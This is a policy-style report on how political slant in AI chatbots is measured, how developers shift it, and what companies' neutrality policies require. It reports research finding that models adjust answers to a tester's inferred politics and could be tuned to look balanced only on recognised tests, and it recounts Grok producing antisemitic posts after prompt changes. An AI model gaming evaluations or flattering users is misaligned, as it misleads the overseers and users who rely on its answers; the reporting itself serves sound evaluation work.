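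Models can also hedge selectively. A model might add "some researchers disagree" to claims that help Republicans but state equally uncertain claims that help Democrats as plain facts. An agency could check for this by measuring calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 90 of every 100 claims it gives a 90% chance of being true should turn out to be true. If only 75 out of 100 such claims proved true when they favoured the left, compared with 90 when they favoured the right, the model would be overconfident in the left's favour, whatever the tester's politics. This test requires claims that eventually get a clear answer, such as a forecast of next year's unemployment rate, so it would work for some disputes about the minimum wage but not for the morality of abortion.

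## How political slant is measured and what the tests find

One conversation reveals very little about a model's political slant, so testers choose a set of prompts, collect the model's answers and score them against some standard of neutrality. Academics, AI companies and journalists have done this in very different ways. Most of their tests find that leading models lean left by American standards, but the results differ on how far, and sometimes on which models are most slanted.

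### Political questionnaires

The easiest method is to give the model a questionnaire written for people. Many researchers have used the Political Compass Test, which contains 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". The respondent picks one of four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers places the respondent on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. Language models nearly always score on the libertarian left.

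In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that a model's result on the Political Compass Test depends heavily on how the tester asks. Ten of the 12 earlier studies they reviewed used prompts worded to make the model pick one of the four answers. When they gave the test to ten models without that pressure, three of the four GPT models gave no usable answer to any proposition, and even the most compliant model failed to pick an option about a quarter of the time. Of the 100 unusable answers they read, 63 argued for both sides. Many people would call such an answer neutral, but the test cannot record it.

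Small changes in wording also affected the results. When the team told GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" each proposition, its position moved further than the gap between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same chart in 2020. The team then had two models argue for or against each proposition in a more natural format, such as a blog post. On about a third of the propositions, a model that had mostly agreed in the multiple-choice version now mostly disagreed, and no answer changed the other way. The multiple-choice format therefore seems to encourage agreement, which would make a model appear left-wing on a questionnaire with more left-wing statements than right-wing ones.

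Those models are now obsolete, but *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* also found that rephrasing the prompt changed models' scores on this test and on a similar one, 8 Values. People's survey answers also shift with the wording, though Röttger and colleagues consider the instability in models much more extreme.

### Questionnaire scores and real decisions

A questionnaire score would still be useful if it predicted how a model handles practical political questions. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, tested this in Switzerland, where citizens vote on national proposals several times a year. He first gave 66 models the questions from Smartvote, a Swiss service that matches voters with candidates, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. The models generally agreed most with the left-wing parties and least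 with the right-wing ones, as earlier studies suggested they would.

He then gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 referendums held between 2021 and 2026 and told them to vote yes or no. Google's Gemini refused 98% of the time in the main version of the test, which left eight models. On the questionnaire, these eight had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with Die Mitte, a centrist party. On the referendums, they agreed more with Die Mitte, by 22 points. A model's questionnaire score did not predict its votes, but with only eight models, the test could easily have missed a real relationship.

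Grok voted no in 45 of the 48 referendums, about equally often on progressive and conservative proposals. Barmettler reads this as an aversion to change. A test with only progressive proposals would have made Grok look right-wing.

The referendum test may also be flawed, because a model trained on the actual outcomes might repeat them. GPT-5.4's votes matched the outcomes 97.9% of the time. A model that repeated the outcomes would look centrist, because Switzerland's centre parties are often on the winning side.

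A questionnaire can probably rank models more reliably than it can place any one model on a political scale. Barmettler cites *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026), which attributed more than 90% of the variation in questionnaire scores to which model was answering and less than 2% to the phrasing.

### Open-ended writing tasks

Real users often ask chatbots to write something but rarely give them questionnaires. In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) built a test from such writing requests. They extracted 212 political issues and 3,916 templates, such as "write a blog about", from 1.77 million opening prompts in real conversations. They worded each issue neutrally ("capitalism"), positively ("capitalism being good") and negatively ("capitalism being bad"). Combining every template with every wording gives 2,490,576 prompts, of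 which they used 636,000.

The researchers tested eight models in November 2024 and collected five answers to each prompt. One of the eight, Llama 3.1 70B, also scored each answer from 1 (only positive about the issue) to 5 (only negative). When the researchers compared these scores with their own labels, they found that the model sometimes mixed up "only" and "mostly" but almost never scored praise as criticism.

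When the prompts were worded neutrally, each model took the same stance in at least half of its answers on more than 70% of the issues. That stance was often balanced. GPT-4o-mini, for example, rarely took sides on the ethics of abortion, but it consistently wrote in favour of gender-inclusive language and of cutting carbon emissions. It usually followed an instruction to argue for or against something, though it often added a little of the opposing argument. The more strongly it favoured a position by default, the harder it was to make it argue the opposite.

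The researchers compared models with voters by subtracting the share against an issue from the share in favour, which gives a score between −1 and +1. On the death penalty, Democratic voters were almost evenly split at −0.04, while the models scored about −0.5. The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 of 20 issues. Their average distance was about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans.

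This is better evidence about everyday use than a questionnaire, because the requests come from real users and each issue appears in a thousand different templates. The comparison with the parties is weaker, because the voter figures come from volunteers on the website iSideWith and the 20 issues are just those that appeared in both datasets. Some of the "neutral" wording is also slanted. For example, a request for a blog about "the reduction of carbon emissions" partly encourages a favourable one.

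### Paired prompts

Paired-prompt tests need no voter data or political map, because they only compare a model's answers to opposing requests. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes the best-documented version, with 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics and nine types of task, including essays, stories, jokes and analysis. One pair concerns Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. A grader, in this case Claude Sonnet 4.5, checks three things:

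- **Even-handedness:** whether both answers are equally helpful, detailed and well supported. Three full paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.
- **Opposing perspectives:** whether the answers acknowledge counterarguments.
- **Refusals:** whether the model declines either request.

| Model | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
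| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 97% | Not given in the text | Not given in the text |
| **Grok 4** | 96% | 34% | Near zero |
| **Claude Opus 4.1** | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| **GPT-5** | 89% | Not given in the text | Not given in the text |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Anthropic has an interest in the outcome. It wrote the test, used its own model as the grader, and trains Claude towards the same idea of even-handedness that the test rewards. But it ranked two competitors above its own models and published the prompts and grading instructions, so others can repeat the work. The comparison was uneven because Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one, and Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably affect the scores.

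The choice of grader affected the results somewhat. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on the even-handedness of 92% of the pairs they both graded, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. But Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one answer only said that the issue was complex, while Claude marked the pair down because that answer didn't do what the user asked. Both graders had the same instructions, so Llama 4's low score partly reflects how Claude interpreted them.

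A bigger limitation is that the test covers only one exchange at a time and gives every topic equal weight, regardless of how much voters care about it. It can also miss a slant that appears only when the user asks an open-ended question.

### Grading for several kinds of bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that looks for specific faults in individual answers. It has about 500 prompts, five for each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. On border policy, one prompt complains of "racist border militarization" and another says that the country "is being invaded". A version of GPT-5 grades each answer for five faults:

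- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering only one side when several are legitimate
- refusing without a good reason

The final score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o scored at worst 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The models did well on neutral prompts, worse on charged ones, and worst on charged liberal ones. The scores have no natural unit, and even the answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity did not score zero. The scores are useful for tracking OpenAI's progress, but an agency could not tell from a score of 0.1 alone whether a chatbot was neutral enough to buy.

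OpenAI also applied the method to real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed any sign of political bias. That percentage is of all responses, including those about nonpolitical subjects such as recipes and computer code. If, hypothetically, one response in 100 concerned politics, 0.01% of all responses could be as much as 1% of the political ones.

Both companies use one model to judge another, which is the only affordable way to grade thousands of answers. However, the grader may have a political slant too. When Sakhawat and colleagues had models classify news articles, the models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning. They also recognised "Far Left" material 19.2% of the time but "Far Right" material only 2.0% of the time. Labelling an article is a different task from comparing two essays, so these figures do not invalidate the company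 tests. But they suggest that agreement between two AI graders is weak evidence that the grades are accurate, because both may make the same mistake.

### Ratings by people of both parties

Another approach is to have the public score the answers. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed Americans anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political topics and asked them to compare the answers' slant. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 evaluations. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. They saw Google's models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. Stanford's business school reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning.

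This method gives the most direct evidence about public trust and does not rely on one researcher's idea of the centre. Its weakness is that people can mistake an unwelcome fact for a slant. That could explain why a Republican would mark down an accurate answer about the 2020 election, but not the Democrats' ratings, because Democrats had little reason to complain about answers that suited them.

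In Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, the researchers say only that "the models look left-slanted to users by default". They did not assess companies' motives, on which the order's encoding rule depends. They also found that a simple instruction to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, especially among Republicans, so a score from a chatbot without such an instruction may not apply to an agency's version that has one.

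### The Washington Post test

The Washington Post published the most widely reported recent test on 24 June 2026. The newspaper asked six models about subjects such as affirmative action, birthright citizenship, the death penalty and healthcare. According to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, researchers designed the questions, the models had to answer in 30 words, and The Post turned personalisation off. A reporter then read the answers and recorded whether each contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both.

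Reports differ on how many questions The Post asked. Seoul Shinmun, a South Korean newspaper, reports 20, each asked five times. But The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* says GPT-5.5 gave a purely right-leaning answer "just once", and Mediaite puts that at 3%. One answer out of 20 would be 5%, while one out of 30 rounds to 3%. All the other published percentages also fit 30 questions, so the table uses that total to convert them into counts.

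| Model | Left-leaning only | Right-leaning only | Both | Left-only minus right-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.5** (OpenAI) | 24 (80%) | 1 (3%) | 5 (17%) | 23 |
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro** | 21 (70%) | 2 (7%) | 7 (23%) | 19 |
| **Arya** (Gab) | 15 (50%) | 1 (3%) | 14 (47%) | 14 |
| **Claude Opus 4.8** (Anthropic) | 13 (43%) | 0 | 17 (57%) | 13 |
| **Grok 4.3** (xAI) | 12 (40%) | 10 (33%) | 8 (27%) | 2 |
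| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** (Google) | 2 (7%) | 0 | 28 (93%) | 2 |

Arya's result is surprising because Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built the model on "Christian values and conservative principles". Google told The Post that it designed Gemini to give balanced responses that "don't favor any political ideology". Anthropic said it trains Claude to treat political viewpoints equally and tests for bias before every launch. The other four companies did not respond. Mediaite notes that The Post has a content partnership with OpenAI, whose model did worst.

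The percentages are rough because the test had only 30 questions. GPT-5.5 gave left-only answers to 24 of them. If The Post had drawn the questions at random from a large pool, the model's true rate across that pool would plausibly be between about 63% and 90% (the 95% confidence interval), so chance alone is very unlikely to explain the leftward result. Grok's 22 one-sided answers split 12 to 10, and 22 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 83% of the time. The test therefore cannot show that Grok leans left.

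But people chose the questions rather than drawing them at random, and a confidence interval does not account for that choice. Asking each question five times tests whether a model answers consistently, but not whether the questions are representative. A different set of 30 questions, with more on crime and school choice and fewer on healthcare, might have produced quite different totals.

The scoring also assumes that each question has one left-wing and one right-wing side. One question was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory. The Decoder reports that only Gemini offered an argument in favour, but many conservatives also oppose wars of conquest, so rejecting the idea is poor evidence of a left-wing slant. The answers on the death penalty are better evidence. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek gave only arguments against it, although most Americans have supported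 it in Gallup's polls for decades.

The 30-word limit drew criticism because few people ask for political answers that short. A balanced answer can fit in 27 words: "Supporters say a higher minimum wage lifts poor workers' pay. Opponents say it eliminates jobs and raises prices. Economists disagree about how large each effect would be." Gemini gave similarly balanced answers to 28 of the 30 questions. But the limit forces models to leave things out, and several left out the conservative argument. They would probably have included it more often in answers of several paragraphs, so the 80% figure is not a reliable estimate of how often ordinary ChatGPT users get one-sided answers.

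### How two methods can rank the same answers differently

Suppose two invented models answer six questions, and a tester records which arguments each answer contains.

| Question | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the minimum wage? | Left only | Both |
| Ban assault weapons? | Left only | Both |
| Abolish the death penalty? | Left only | Left only |
| Extend the border wall? | Right only | Both |
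| Cut corporate taxes? | Right only | Both |
| Fund private school places? | Right only | Both |

One way to score the models is to subtract the number of right-only answers from the number of left-only answers. Model A scores 3 − 3 = 0, or perfectly neutral, and Model B scores 1 − 0 = 1, or slightly left. Another way is to count the answers that present both sides, which gives Model B five out of six and Model A none. Model A is neutral only on average, because every user gets a one-sided answer.

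In the Post's results, Grok and Gemini each had two more left-only than right-only answers, so subtracting one count from the other makes them look equally neutral. But Gemini gave both sides 93% of the time and Grok only 27%. An agency might judge the two models alike under a contract that required a model not to "systematically" favour a side, as the Energy Department's does, but would judge them differently under one that required balanced answers.

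Rankings can reverse when the task changes. The company Vetto tests models with simulated users of nine different political outlooks, who keep pressing their case, and has a panel of four models judge the answers. Grok 4.3 came first, passing 72% of the scenarios at the first attempt, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 57%, GPT-5.5 at 34% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 30%. The most common failure was drifting towards the user's opinion under sustained pressure, which The Post's single questions could not detect. Vetto's results deserve some caution, because the benchmark has only six scenarios for each outlook and comes from the company itself. Still, an agency choosing between Grok and Gemini would reach opposite conclusions depending on which of the two tests it used.

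### The government's tests of Chinese models

The federal government has itself tested models for political content, though so far its published work has concerned China. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told a testing centre in the Commerce Department to examine Chinese models for censorship and alignment with Communist Party talking points. At the end of September 2025, the centre reported that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as the American models used for comparison.

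General political tests can miss this kind of slant, so a specialised test was necessary. Barmettler found no significant difference between Chinese and Western models on Swiss policy questions. In IssueBench, Alibaba's Qwen responded much like the American models on most issues, but it wrote far more favourably about China's political system and was usually neutral about the country's internet restrictions.

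The centre could run similar tests on American models, some of which it had already used for comparison. Anyone can send questions to a commercial chatbot, but setting a standard for judging the answers is harder. A tester looking for Communist Party narratives can list specific false claims and count how often a model repeats them. But most disputes between Republicans and Democrats mix facts with values, so no comparable list would settle whether an answer about immigration was neutral.

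The centre is also poorly placed to judge a domestic political dispute. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If the centre found that a chatbot was biased against the president, the developer would have good reason to question the centre's independence. Publishing a test method that outsiders could repeat would answer much of that objection, but GSA's contract clause lets the government test models without committing to publish its method.

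### When a model recognises the test

All these methods depend on a model answering a tester much as it would answer anyone else. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested whether models do so in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*. Sycophancy is a model's habit of telling users what they seem to want to hear. The researchers gave six leading models standard political questions, including 500 survey questions that sharply divide Democrats and Republicans, and changed only how the person asking described themselves. They collected 30,990 responses.

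| Who is asking | Share of answers closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' |
|---|---|
| **No description** | 70–77% |
| **A progressive Democrat** | 85–93% |
| **A conservative Republican** | 14–43% |

The Republican description moved every model from the Democratic side of the midpoint to the Republican side. The Democratic description had about one eighth as large an effect on the researchers' main measure. The researchers suspected that the models were already adapting to an imagined left-leaning questioner, so they asked the models who the questioner probably was. In 94% of 353 responses, the models described a researcher, pollster or academic, often citing the multiple-choice format as the clue. When the researchers gave no description of the questioner and asked which answer that person wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time. Telling the models that an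 academic was running the test changed their answers very little, which fits the idea that they had already assumed this.

The effect is lopsided partly because a model that sides with Democrats on 75% of questions has much more room to move right than left. A model's account of its own assumptions may also differ from what produced its answers. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that the default leftward lean is real, and most users do not state their politics. But their results rule out treating a single score as a fixed property of the model.

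This could determine whether a model passes a compliance test. Suppose an agency required that no more than half of a model's answers to these 500 questions be closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans'. The same six models would all fail if the tester gave no description and pass if the tester claimed to be a conservative Republican. Mentioning "woke AI" or Trump's order in the test might have a similar effect, although the researchers did not try this. The chatbot could then go back to its usual answers when a veteran asked it about healthcare.

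If a model can distinguish a multiple-choice test from an ordinary request, its developer could also train it to be balanced on tests without changing how it writes speeches or summarises the news. A company that repeatedly trains against one benchmark may produce the same result by accident. Keeping the questions secret makes such training harder, but a model can still recognise the format.

An agency can reduce the problem by testing with the kinds of requests its staff and the public make, and by varying who appears to be asking. It would then report a range of scores for each model. Törnberg and Schimmel recommend mapping a model's answers across realistic users in this way, and Röttger and colleagues advise researchers to limit their conclusions to the setting they tested. For a benefits chatbot, a test might show that answers about eligibility stay the same whatever the user's politics.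 This is a much narrower finding than "neutral", but the agency could check it again after every update.

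## How developers change a model's politics and what else changes

A vendor whose chatbot fails a neutrality test can change the instructions the model receives, the weights that produce its answers, or the software around it, all without building a new model. These methods vary widely in cost, and an agency would notice some much more easily than others.

| Method | Cost to the vendor | How long the change lasts | What a buyer can see |
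|---|---|---|---|
| **Edit the system prompt** | A few hours, mostly for testing | Until someone edits the prompt again | The full text, if the vendor discloses it |
| **Fine-tune on chosen examples** | Dozens or hundreds of sample answers and a short training run | As long as the vendor uses those weights | The changed answers, but not the examples unless the vendor hands them over |
| **Reward even-handed answers** | A large training effort, usually possible only for the developer | As long as the vendor uses those weights | Any published principles, but rarely the ratings |
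| **Filter or refuse topics** | Little money, but a less useful chatbot | Until the vendor removes the filter | The refusals, but not everything that triggers them |
| **Require cited sources** | Search fees and slower answers | The rule lasts, but search results keep changing | The links, but not the sources the model passed over |
| **Offer a government version** | Separate testing and maintenance for every update | As long as the vendor maintains it | The differences, if the agency compares it with the public version |

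### Changing the instructions

A vendor would edit the system prompt, rerun its tests and adjust the wording until the scores improved. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told PolitiFact that "a single sentence can fundamentally change" how a chatbot responds. Anthropic puts instructions on political neutrality in Claude's system prompt but warns that this is "not a foolproof method".

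The same instruction may work better on one model than on another. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave models political personas and then the Political Compass Test. Right-wing authoritarian personas moved every model in the intended direction. Left-wing libertarian personas made all the models more libertarian, but the smaller ones did not consistently move left on economics. A vendor that switches to a new model therefore needs to retest its old instructions.

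An agency may also receive a model without the instructions that made it look neutral. Anthropic's neutrality prompt applies on its own website, Claude.ai. Customers that connect their software to Claude through the API write their own instructions and can configure Claude to reflect their own values. Claude's published even-handedness scores include the effect of the Claude.ai prompt, so they may not apply to a chatbot that an integrator builds through the API.

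A developer can also alter a model's internal calculations while it is writing. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that researchers did this by adjusting the output of certain attention heads, the components that control how much a model draws on each earlier part of the text. This moved answers towards a chosen ideology in several languages without any fine-tuning. The method requires access to the model's internals, so a company reselling someone else's closed model could not use it. An agency that requested only the system prompt would miss the adjustment.

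### Fine-tuning and its side effects

A vendor fine-tunes a model by training it on sample questions and answers that the vendor has written. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) showed that a few hundred examples on one subject can change a model's politics on many others.

In one study, researchers wrote right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to 200 economics questions, all in dry academic prose. They then trained a separate copy of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, on each set. Another model scored the political lean of each copy's answers on ten other subjects, including criminal justice and the environment. On average, the right-trained copy moved 0.19 to the right of the original and the left-trained copy moved 0.17 to the left. Right-trained models also became more likely to choose a right turn at a fork.

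The shifts were small on an outside benchmark based on American opinion surveys. The original model had a partisan score of 0.05, where higher scores are further left. Right-leaning training lowered the score to 0.01, and left-leaning training raised it to 0.07. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size.

Training for ordinary business tasks had similar effects. Graham and his colleagues trained on 62 questions about topics such as pricing and investment, with right- or left-leaning answers, and produced about three quarters of the shift that the full economics sets produced. Fifty examples of workplace advice that treated individual complaints as systemic problems moved the model 0.15 to the left. An agency that commissioned a personnel chatbot could unintentionally change the model's politics this way.

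The balanced economics answers also moved the model, in this case to the right. Graham and colleagues conclude that even balanced economics has right-wing associations for the model. Another possibility is that GPT-4.1 initially leaned left, so moving towards balance meant moving right. A vendor that trained on balanced answers would still have to measure the model's politics afterwards.

A general quality check would probably have missed these changes. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the politically trained models stayed within one percentage point of the original's accuracy. But when the researchers asked eight open questions of the form "What do you think about [group]?", 28% of the right-trained model's answers contained extreme views, compared with none of the original's. The left-trained model, asked to make the best case for violent revolution, argued that redistributing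 power usually requires violence or a credible threat of it.

The right-trained model also became more extreme on a test for hard-left views, scoring 0.31 against the original's 0.11. A shift to the right alone would not explain this, so the training may also have weakened the model's general restraint. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025), whose experiment involved fine-tuning identical models towards conservative and liberal views, cites earlier evidence that even harmless fine-tuning can undermine safety training.

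Accurate training data does not guarantee truthful answers either. In another experiment, Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 100 accurate answers about food safety written in the style of a wellness magazine. The model's score for challenging users' dangerous delusions then fell from 0.74 to 0.58. A vendor that changed only a chatbot's tone to satisfy the neutrality principle could therefore make it worse at truth-seeking.

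When the researchers put five of the training examples in the original model's system prompt, its economics answers moved almost as far as after fine-tuning, but its answers on other subjects generally moved much less. Prompting is therefore probably safer than fine-tuning for a vendor that wants to correct a model's answers on one subject.

Mixing in an equal amount of general training data reduced the shifts unevenly. The right-trained model still shifted significantly on two of the ten subjects, while the left-trained model still shifted significantly on all ten, but about half as much as before. The experiments covered only models that do not reason at length before answering, so newer models may respond differently.

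Fine-tuning a model for ordinary tasks can also change its scores on political questionnaires. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* reports that every fine-tuning task changed the scores of Mistral, one of the four models tested. An agency therefore has good reason to repeat its political tests after any fine-tuning, including fine-tuning it does itself.

### Rewarding even-handed answers

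Anthropic uses what it calls character training, which rewards answers that fit a list of traits the company has written, to make Claude's answers more even-handed. One trait is answering so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Anthropic writes in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) that it builds neutrality into the model this way and then reinforces it with the system prompt.

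The training changes the weights, so it should still have some effect when a customer replaces the system prompt. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how large that effect is, because the company's posts give scores for finished models but don't compare the same model with and without the training.

One of the published traits rules out rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views" or serve as political advertising, but elsewhere in the same post, Anthropic wants Claude to make the best case for most viewpoints on request. A buyer may also find these aims hard to reconcile, because a good campaign speech makes the best case for a viewpoint and serves as political advertising. The list does not settle which aim takes priority, so a buyer would have to request a speech to find out how Claude responds.

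### Filters, sources and government versions

A filter is separate software that checks a user's request or the model's draft answer and blocks certain subjects. In 2024 Google restricted Gemini's answers about elections and directed users to its search engine instead. Filters are cheap and predictable, but they can also block ordinary work. A filter on immigration questions, for example, would stop an immigration officer from using the chatbot to summarise a new policy. Filters could also cause a vendor to fail a neutrality test, since OpenAI counts unjustified political refusals as a form of bias.

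Requiring sources lets users check an answer, but it makes neutrality depend on the search system as well as the model. OpenAI left web search out of its bias test because separate systems find and select the sources. In an Anthropic test, two of its models searched the web 92% and 95% of the time when asked about the 2026 midterms. That suggests users will usually get current information, but it does not show whether the sources were politically balanced.

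A government version can combine any of these methods. Anthropic has offered special Claude models to national security agencies since June 2025, though it designed them for classified work, not to meet neutrality rules. A separate version would let a vendor satisfy federal terms without changing its public chatbot, but tests of the public chatbot would then no longer apply to the government's version. In its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) promises more transparency when it adapts a model significantly, for example because of local laws. But the promise covers its consumer products, so an agency would need its own disclosure terms in the contract.

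### Grok in July 2025

The best-known failed attempt to change a chatbot's politics involved xAI's Grok, which replies publicly to users of Elon Musk's X. Musk had criticised Grok for "parroting legacy media". According to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), xAI changed Grok's system prompt over the weekend of 5–6 July, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated.

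Fortune (2025) reported that the change happened on 7 July and that users were noticing more conservative answers. One user said Grok had cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, in an answer saying that electing more Democrats would be harmful.

On Tuesday 8 July Grok posted antisemitic comments, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Some replies contained unprompted Nazi references. That day xAI removed the instruction about political incorrectness, began deleting posts and, in the evening, paused Grok's replies. The next day Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". X's chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, resigned the same day but did not say whether Grok was the reason.

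xAI later apologised and gave a fuller explanation. As Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported, the company traced the problem to a change in the code that feeds Grok on X, made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The change had brought back an outdated instruction that led Grok to copy the tone of posts on X, even extremist ones, according to The Decoder. xAI blamed the instructions and not the underlying language model. It deleted the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

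Grok 4, released on 9 July, soon had related problems, which xAI described in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. When a user asked for its surname, Grok 4 searched the web, found the meme about the earlier posts and called itself "MechaHitler". When a user asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said so that it could agree with them. xAI added an instruction to rely on "independent analysis" and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. But MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* found that the revised prompt still included an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

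If xAI's explanation is right, a few lines of text were enough to make a commercial chatbot produce Nazi propaganda within a day, without any retraining. The line about political incorrectness may not have been enough by itself, because xAI changed several instructions at nearly the same time and Grok was also taking in live posts, some from users trying to provoke it. The same line later appeared in Grok 4's prompt, which suggests it does not always have this effect, although Grok 4 was a different model with other new instructions. xAI also had an obvious interest in blaming old code rather than a change that suited Musk's complaints, and outsiders could not check the whole system.

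Grok praised Hitler even though its instructions required politically incorrect claims to be well substantiated, and no evidence could substantiate that praise. The episode shows that a sensible condition in a model's instructions may not restrain it. A vendor that told its model to avoid "woke" answers but stay truthful would be relying on the same kind of condition.

The xAI episode also shows that a single test before purchase can guarantee little, because xAI added and removed the instruction within about three days. A similar failure in a federal chatbot could be over before GSA's seven-day deadline for reporting it.

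### What the companies' policies require

OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to be objective by default. On factual questions, they should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions such as euthanasia, they should generally give context without taking a side, but they should state clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong. When views differ, the October 2025 version tells models to give each view attention according to its "level of acceptance and evidential support", but does not rank these two criteria.

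Companies that build on OpenAI's models can override this default. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model does so even though the user may not know about the instruction. An agency therefore cannot assume that every product built on OpenAI's models follows the default.

OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. It dropped most of the detailed style guidance but kept objectivity as one of the firmer defaults, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). Users and companies can still ask for a particular perspective, but the model must not infer that they want one. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an example in which a user who once mentioned being "a committed Democrat" asks about a Supreme Court decision. The model should give both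 supporters' and critics' views rather than write its answer to please Democrats.

The rule addresses the sycophancy that Törnberg and Schimmel measured, but it is only an aim so far. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported that OpenAI acknowledges its current models do not fully follow the revised document.

Anthropic treats *Claude's Constitution*, its main policy document, as the final authority on Claude's intended character. In more detailed political guidance, Anthropic instructs Claude to avoid volunteering political opinions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and describe each side's views in a way that side would recognise. An agency can test the last of these more easily than "objectivity", by showing conservatives a summary of the conservative position and asking whether it is fair.

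Google says it wants Gemini to give balanced responses, and Meta described a similar goal when it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Meta wrote that leading models had historically leaned left because of the training data available online, and that it wanted Llama to explain both sides of contentious issues. It also reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of prompts on debated subjects, down from 7% for an earlier model. Anthropic later measured a 9% refusal rate for Llama 4 on Anthropic's own questions, so a company's claim to have fixed a problem may depend on the test it chose.

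### Which changes companies attribute to the order

OpenAI's bias study and Anthropic's posts on political bias and election safeguards do not mention Trump's order, but journalists made the connection. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) discussed OpenAI's study alongside the order and said it was unclear how companies could comply. Roytburg (2025), in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating*, discussed Anthropic's post in the context of the administration's campaign against "woke" AI.

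Some of the policies are older than the order. Meta announced its goal for Llama 4 more than three months earlier, and OpenAI emphasised "intellectual freedom" in a February 2025 revision of the Model Spec. Both came after Trump returned to office, however, so the timing does not rule out political influence. OpenAI gave a different reason for its October 2026 revision, arguing in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models need better judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

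Anthropic's case is more disputed. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* pointed to a trait about respecting "the importance of traditional values and institutions" and concluded that the company was adapting Claude to current political demands. In a November 2025 post, Anthropic presented that trait as an example of its training since early 2024, when Joe Biden was president. But it also revises Claude's traits regularly, and it had only recently added the full list of neutrality instructions to Claude's system prompt when it published the post, almost four months after the order.

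The companies' silence is weak evidence that the order had no effect, because a company that sells to people of every party, in many countries, has good reason not to advertise that it changed its chatbot to please one government. Anthropic publishes the Claude.ai system prompts, so outsiders can read the instructions it gives the model there, but they cannot check changes in training the same way.

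## United States measures beyond federal purchasing

A developer can avoid the federal purchasing rules by not selling to the government. Since 2025, officials have also tried to influence the politics of the chatbots that the public uses, mainly through consumer protection law. Meanwhile, the Trump administration has accused states of imposing their own values on AI, mostly through laws on discrimination by algorithms, and has tried to stop them.

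### Missouri's letters about a ranking of presidents

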